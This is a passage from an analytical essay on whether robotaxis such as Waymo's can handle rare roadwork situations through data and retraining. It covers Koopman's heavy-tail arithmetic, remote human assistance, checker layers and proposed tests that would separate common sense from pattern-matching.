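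Waymo's rivals also rely on data but design their systems differently. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. The companies say these networks can reason like people. Tesla uses only cameras, while Waymo also uses lidar, radar and HD maps, and has a separate layer that checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic law. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Axios pointed out that the standards Waymo recommends also benefit Waymo, which has a head start.

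They also disagree about how much a developer can learn from miles driven under human supervision. Waymo calls improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone a "false summit", and Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving* treats the remark as a criticism of Tesla. Waymo argues that a supervising driver may hide problems that appear only when the car drives by itself. At roadworks, for instance, if the driver takes over early, the developer can't see what the car would have done next.

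Waymo uses a vision-language model to give its driving system "hints" in situations far outside the usual training data. One of its examples is a police officer giving hand signals at a collision. Waymo therefore agrees with Marcus that some scenes need knowledge from outside driving, but it expects a trained network to supply it.

The November 2026 recall over police hand signals is evidence that the whole system was unreliable. It is weaker evidence against the language model, because the driving system may have given the model's hints too little weight.

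### The heavy tail in numbers

Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon, has long doubted that developers can find and fix enough rare cases. He warned in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (June 2018) that a cycle of driving, failing and fixing might never make a car acceptably safe. He gave numbers in the slides for *Software Risk and Autonomy* (October 2018).

Suppose a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles, and its developer tests it for a billion miles and fixes every problem found. The car meets about 1,000 surprises. How much the fixes help depends on how many different kinds of surprise exist.

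| | Few kinds | Many kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of the same kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Share of kinds seen in the test | Nearly all, about 10 times each | About 1 percent, nearly all only once |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | Very many, with luck | 1.01 million |

If there are many kinds of surprise, the developer fixes about 1,000 of them and leaves about 99,000. The average distance between surprises rises only from 1 million to 1.01 million miles. To halve the rate of surprises, the developer would have to see half the kinds, which takes about 69 billion miles. A fleet that drove 5 million miles a week would need more than 260 years.

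A developer can use its own records to estimate which column applies. A rule that the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out puts the chance that the next surprise is of a new kind at roughly the share of past surprises whose kind occurred only once. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be one-offs, so the next would have about a 99 percent chance of being new. With 100 kinds, hardly any would be one-offs, so the next would probably be of a kind already seen.

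### How far a fix reaches

One reply is that fixes generalise. A network that learns to stay out of one coned-off lane should also stay out of similar ones. The next table extends Koopman's example of 100,000 kinds by assuming that each fix also removes related kinds.

| Kinds that one fix removes | Surprises prevented after a billion miles | Miles between surprises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.01 million |
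| 10 | 10% | 1.1 million |
| 100 | 63% | 2.7 million |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% | 22 billion |

The dispute is therefore largely about how many related situations each fix covers. The cycle of driving and retraining works very well if that number is a thousand, but hardly helps if it is ten.

The evidence is mixed. Training on work zones in Los Angeles improved a driving model's accuracy in nearly every other city. But some fixes have failed even in the situation they were meant for. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 and updated their software because the cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. Cars in Austin, Texas, kept doing so after the update, a spokesperson for the school district told Education Week (2026).

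In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), Koopman suggested that end-to-end learning may be partly to blame. End-to-end learning makes sophisticated behaviour easier to obtain, but once a network has learned an unwanted behaviour, the training data that will remove it can be hard to find. He called this speculation. Waymo rejects purely end-to-end driving, but it said in December 2025 that training corrections pass through its whole model, so it could face a similar difficulty.

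Waymo's entries into freeway work zones can be counted as one kind of edge case or several. If they are all one kind, the company saw it repeatedly, and the June update should have prevented more of them. But a missed ramp sign, a gap between cones and a police traffic break may be three separate kinds, in which case the November blockade was a new problem. Engineers would need to establish which of these share a cause before they could estimate the size of the tail of rare cases.

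Simulation could show a developer more kinds of roadworks and closures. Waymo can change the weather, the time of day and the behaviour of other road users in a recorded scene, and the simulated traffic reacts to the car. A developer could turn one recorded lane closure into thousands of variations. Koopman objected in 2018 that simulation tests only what people have thought of. Generative models weaken that objection because they can combine cones, workers and vehicles in ways nobody specified. Koopman now expects them to help with unusual combinations but doubts they will be enough, because they too depend on the statistics of their training data.

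### Getting by without full understanding

Koopman concludes that safety requires developers to catch enough rare cases for the remaining risk to be acceptable, not every one. He thinks reaching this point by training alone is at least a decade away, if it is possible at all. Until then, he argues, robotaxis operating outside tightly limited conditions need people to supply common sense.

His four requirements for that help apply directly to roadworks:

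1. The car has to know when to ask. The seven Waymos in the Bay Area drove between the cones.
2. The remote worker needs to know what happened earlier, such as whether the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back.
3. The worker needs enough time and control to solve the problem.
4. The company has to keep human mistakes rare, because the car often cannot detect them.

Koopman supports this arrangement in principle but criticises how companies describe it. He rejects the idea that remote staff only give optional advice. Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's self-driving work, made a similar point in an interview that strangecosmos quotes in *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*. In his view, companies have moved the person out of sight rather than really removing them, although he added that he didn't know the full extent of remote staff's involvement.

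Automatic limits can prevent some unsafe actions. Koopman's 2018 slides pair a complex "doer", which drives, with a simple "checker", which blocks unsafe actions. Waymo's validation layer follows a similar principle. A checker can easily enforce a speed limit or a minimum distance to an obstacle. It can't keep the vehicle out of a closed lane unless it receives data showing that the lane is closed, because driving into the empty buffer behind the cones breaks no physical limit.

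The hardest requirement is recognizing when to ask for help, since trained systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. A human driver can notice that something is odd without understanding it. Koopman once saw a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road, and slowed down because the scene felt wrong. This prevented an accident, and he worked out only afterwards that the dog was straining against a leash he could not see.

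### Does a machine need what a driver uses?

A machine may not need world knowledge to handle a scene where a person uses it, although much of the argument for common sense infers that it does. People play chess with experience and intuition, but as LeCun remarked to Manyika, a $30 gadget can beat them. Marcus accepts that brute force worked for chess but argues that it doesn't extend to streets, where nobody can list all the situations in advance.

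The inference also assumes that no simpler method works often enough, but at roadworks simpler methods work fairly well. A car can look up when a lane reverses instead of remembering it as a commuter does. A person thinks about the crew behind the cones, but a small network trained on simulated work zones roughly matched a much larger language-based model. Even at Marcus's parade, if the right action is to stop and wait, a car needs only a rule to stop for crowds, although that rule would not help it choose a detour or decide when to stop waiting.

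An article in CTech proposes measuring a car's common sense during routine driving, such as by checking whether it understands that temporary construction signs override lane markings. But a car could pass that check by following one explicit rule, so correct behaviour in a familiar scene is weak evidence of common sense, even though it is useful for safety.

A failure is equally hard to interpret. A car that enters a closed lane may lack knowledge, or it may have recognised the closure but given another hazard priority, a possibility that Waymo's recall report leaves open. Koopman counts any mistake without an equipment fault as an edge case on which the car had too little training. That definition covers both cases, so it can't distinguish missing knowledge from a wrong priority.

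### Two meanings of "just perception"

In simulation, planners drove badly even with perfect detection, so roadworks are not "just a perception problem" if that phrase means the car only needs to find the cones, signs and people.

The phrase can also cover everything a network infers from an image, including that a crew has closed the lane. This is much more plausible, but it no longer excludes world knowledge. A network trained on billions of images and captions from the internet has probably learned that people in reflective vests work near cones and that drivers keep out of those areas. That knowledge is part of its perception when it labels a lane as closed.

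In Waymo's design, the fast encoder and the vision-language model both process camera images. If Waymo retrained the vision-language model to recognise lane closures, engineers could describe the change as either better perception or more world knowledge.

Davis and Marcus had already treated common sense as part of vision in 2015. They noted that a viewer looking at a photograph of a kitchen can identify the top of a distant chair only because it matches a nearer one, and infers that there is a table under the tablecloth. A driver similarly infers that a lane is closed from a few visible cones and a truck that hides the rest. It is more useful to ask what a system learned from, and whether it still works when the scene changes, than whether its skill counts as perception or knowledge.

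### Tests that would separate the views

One test uses scenes that contain the same objects but call for different actions, which software that only lists objects can't tell apart. Koopman describes two scenes that each contain a person, a pole and a stop sign. If the person is a pedestrian resting a hand on a permanent sign, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If the person is a worker holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to SLOW.

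A similar pair of scenes could use a row of cones that closes the right-hand lane, with a gap where two are missing. In the first scene, a worker has moved the two cones and is beckoning cars through because a crane blocks the other lane. In the second, a truck has just knocked them over. The remaining cones are in the same places, but cars are meant to drive through the gap only in the first scene.

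Testers would also have to check for shortcuts. A network might learn that a reflective vest near a stop sign means "stay stopped", so some scenes should show a worker in a vest leaning on a permanent sign. Koopman's example of a student with a stop sign printed on a T-shirt would test for another shortcut. A car that passed these tests would be using context, but it may have learned to do so from thousands of similar scenes.

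A stricter test needs a layout that is absent from all training data. Nobody can confirm this for a model trained on much of the internet, but testers could invent a layout after training ends and keep it secret. For example, a crew might close a lane with a chain of blue hoops and work behind it. Most drivers would probably understand that the lane is closed from the position of the hoops and the people beyond them.

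Researchers could then train three models on the same driving data: one pretrained on internet text and images, one pretrained on video without text, and one with no pretraining. They would repeat the test with many invented layouts, because one success could be luck.

| Result | View it would support |
|---|---|
| People keep out of the closed lanes, but all three models enter, even with much more data | Learning from patterns does not supply common sense |
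| The model that started from video keeps out, but the one that started from text and images does not | Cars need a world model that does not depend on language |
| Errors on new layouts fall steadily as developers add data about other layouts | More data and larger models can cover the tail |
| The models cannot interpret the hoops, but they slow down and ask for help in time | Limits and human help can replace full understanding |

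Several of these results could occur together. For instance, errors might fall with more data but stay too high for a car without remote help. The test of a car that can request remote help must also measure how often it stops at ordinary sites, because a car that requested help at every cone would otherwise pass easily.

Waymo could run an easier test by replaying its own records of the 2026 freeway entries in simulation, once without the language model's hints and once with more weight on them. If the extra weight kept the cars out of the work zones, the system already had the necessary knowledge but didn't use it. If none of the hints included a closure, the knowledge was missing or the model failed to apply it.
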